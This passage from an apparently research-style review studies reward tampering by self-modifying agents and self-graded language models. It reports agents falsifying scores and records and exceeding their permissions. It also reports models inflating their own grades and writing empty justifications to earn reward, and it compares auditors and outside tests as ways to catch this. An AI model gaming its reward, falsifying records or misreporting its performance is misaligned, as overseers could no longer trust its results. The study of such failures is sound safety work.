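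These percentages are rates of reported tampering, not proven tampering. A round can include many edits, and each gives the auditor another chance to make a mistake. If the auditor had an independent 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, it would report tampering in 48% of rounds made up of ten such edits. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the planted ones, which were designed to resemble tampering, and the auditor also misses real cases. The differences between systems may partly reflect how much code each changes in a round.

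The inherited faults are more worrying for anyone who relies on the final score. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some faults from the first ten rounds were still present in the best agents after 80 to 100 rounds, so selection for high scores had not removed them. An auditor who compared only the last two versions would miss these faults, because both versions would contain them.

An outside test that reran each version with separate scoring would probably catch false scores and altered records, but it could still pass a version that did the tasks well while exceeding its permissions. Choosing on evidence alone offers less protection because it takes the record as given, and about 30% of the findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine concerned recording. The test for steering would catch records that show success whatever happens, but not an access breach that leaves the evidence accurate.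 Goal translation would catch a score whose meaning has changed, but not a result credited to the wrong version. Current-model evaluation would reject a false record only if the agent's goal concerned real performance and the agent could foresee the harm.

Rejecting every round with a finding would have discarded 63.1% of the rounds in the Darwin Gödel Machine, along with any useful edits in them. Removing only the suspect lines would discard less, but it requires an auditor that can locate them. GPT 5.6 Sol, the best model at this, still missed 13.3% of the planted tampering and flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits.

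### When a model's own grade is its reward

The agents in the systems above could influence a measurement that someone else had set up. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* studies a simpler case, in which a model grades its own answer and may receive that grade as its reward.

The paper first proves a lemma. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one action, available in every state, always gives an observed reward of 1. Suppose also that an honest action never has an expected immediate reward above r, where r is less than 1. With discount factor γ, the two choices compare as follows:

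Manipulate at every step: 1 / (1 − γ)

Act honestly now, then do whatever pays best: at most r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, so manipulation is always better for the agent. If honest work can earn at most 0.8, each honest step leaves the agent at least 0.2 worse off than manipulation would, measured at the time it takes the step. The lemma describes an agent that already acts optimally, so it doesn't establish that training will find the manipulation.

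In the experiment, two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the model's reward was an outside score for its answer. In the second, the model also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, its own grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between their results points to the effect of using the model's own grade as the reward.

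Grade inflation is the average grade a model gives itself minus its average accuracy. On summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward and about 0.55 when they did not, so the reward seems to account for about 0.37 of the 0.92. Llama's accuracy on summaries was about 0.05 with self-graded rewards, compared with 0.20 under outside scoring. Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the answers right.

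The figure of 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence, because the outside score for summaries measures how many words they share with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The comparison between conditions avoids most of this problem, but it doesn't show that the models came to believe their summaries were good, since writing a high grade was also the action that earned reward.

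The test for steering would have flagged self-graded reward before training began, because the model can choose any grade regardless of how good its answer is. An outside test would have caught the result, since accuracy was low while grades were high, and it would not have blocked changes that improved the answers. Choosing a grader by how well its grades fit the evidence would also work, but only if the evidence included some outside scores. Current-model evaluation is less reliable, because the earlier model may already overrate its summaries. Requiring grades to keep their old meaning would flag a rise in the grades of old answers, but it would also block a legitimate correction that lowered them.

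Self-grading can nevertheless produce real improvement for a time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it according to how likely it was to say "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as that of a model trained with the true answers. The model couldn't simply write down a perfect grade, which may be why it first learned to solve the problems.

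With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty justifications that made a "Yes" more likely. Averaging the judgments of four models didn't prevent the collapse. In a separate comparison, two judges that stayed fixed during training also began to give misleading rewards, which is further reason to doubt that an earlier model can check a later one. Giving the judge the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, and giving it 10% kept accuracy stable. But each of these problems has a single correct number, and true answers are harder to supply for tasks such as summarising, where the self-graded models inflated their grades most.
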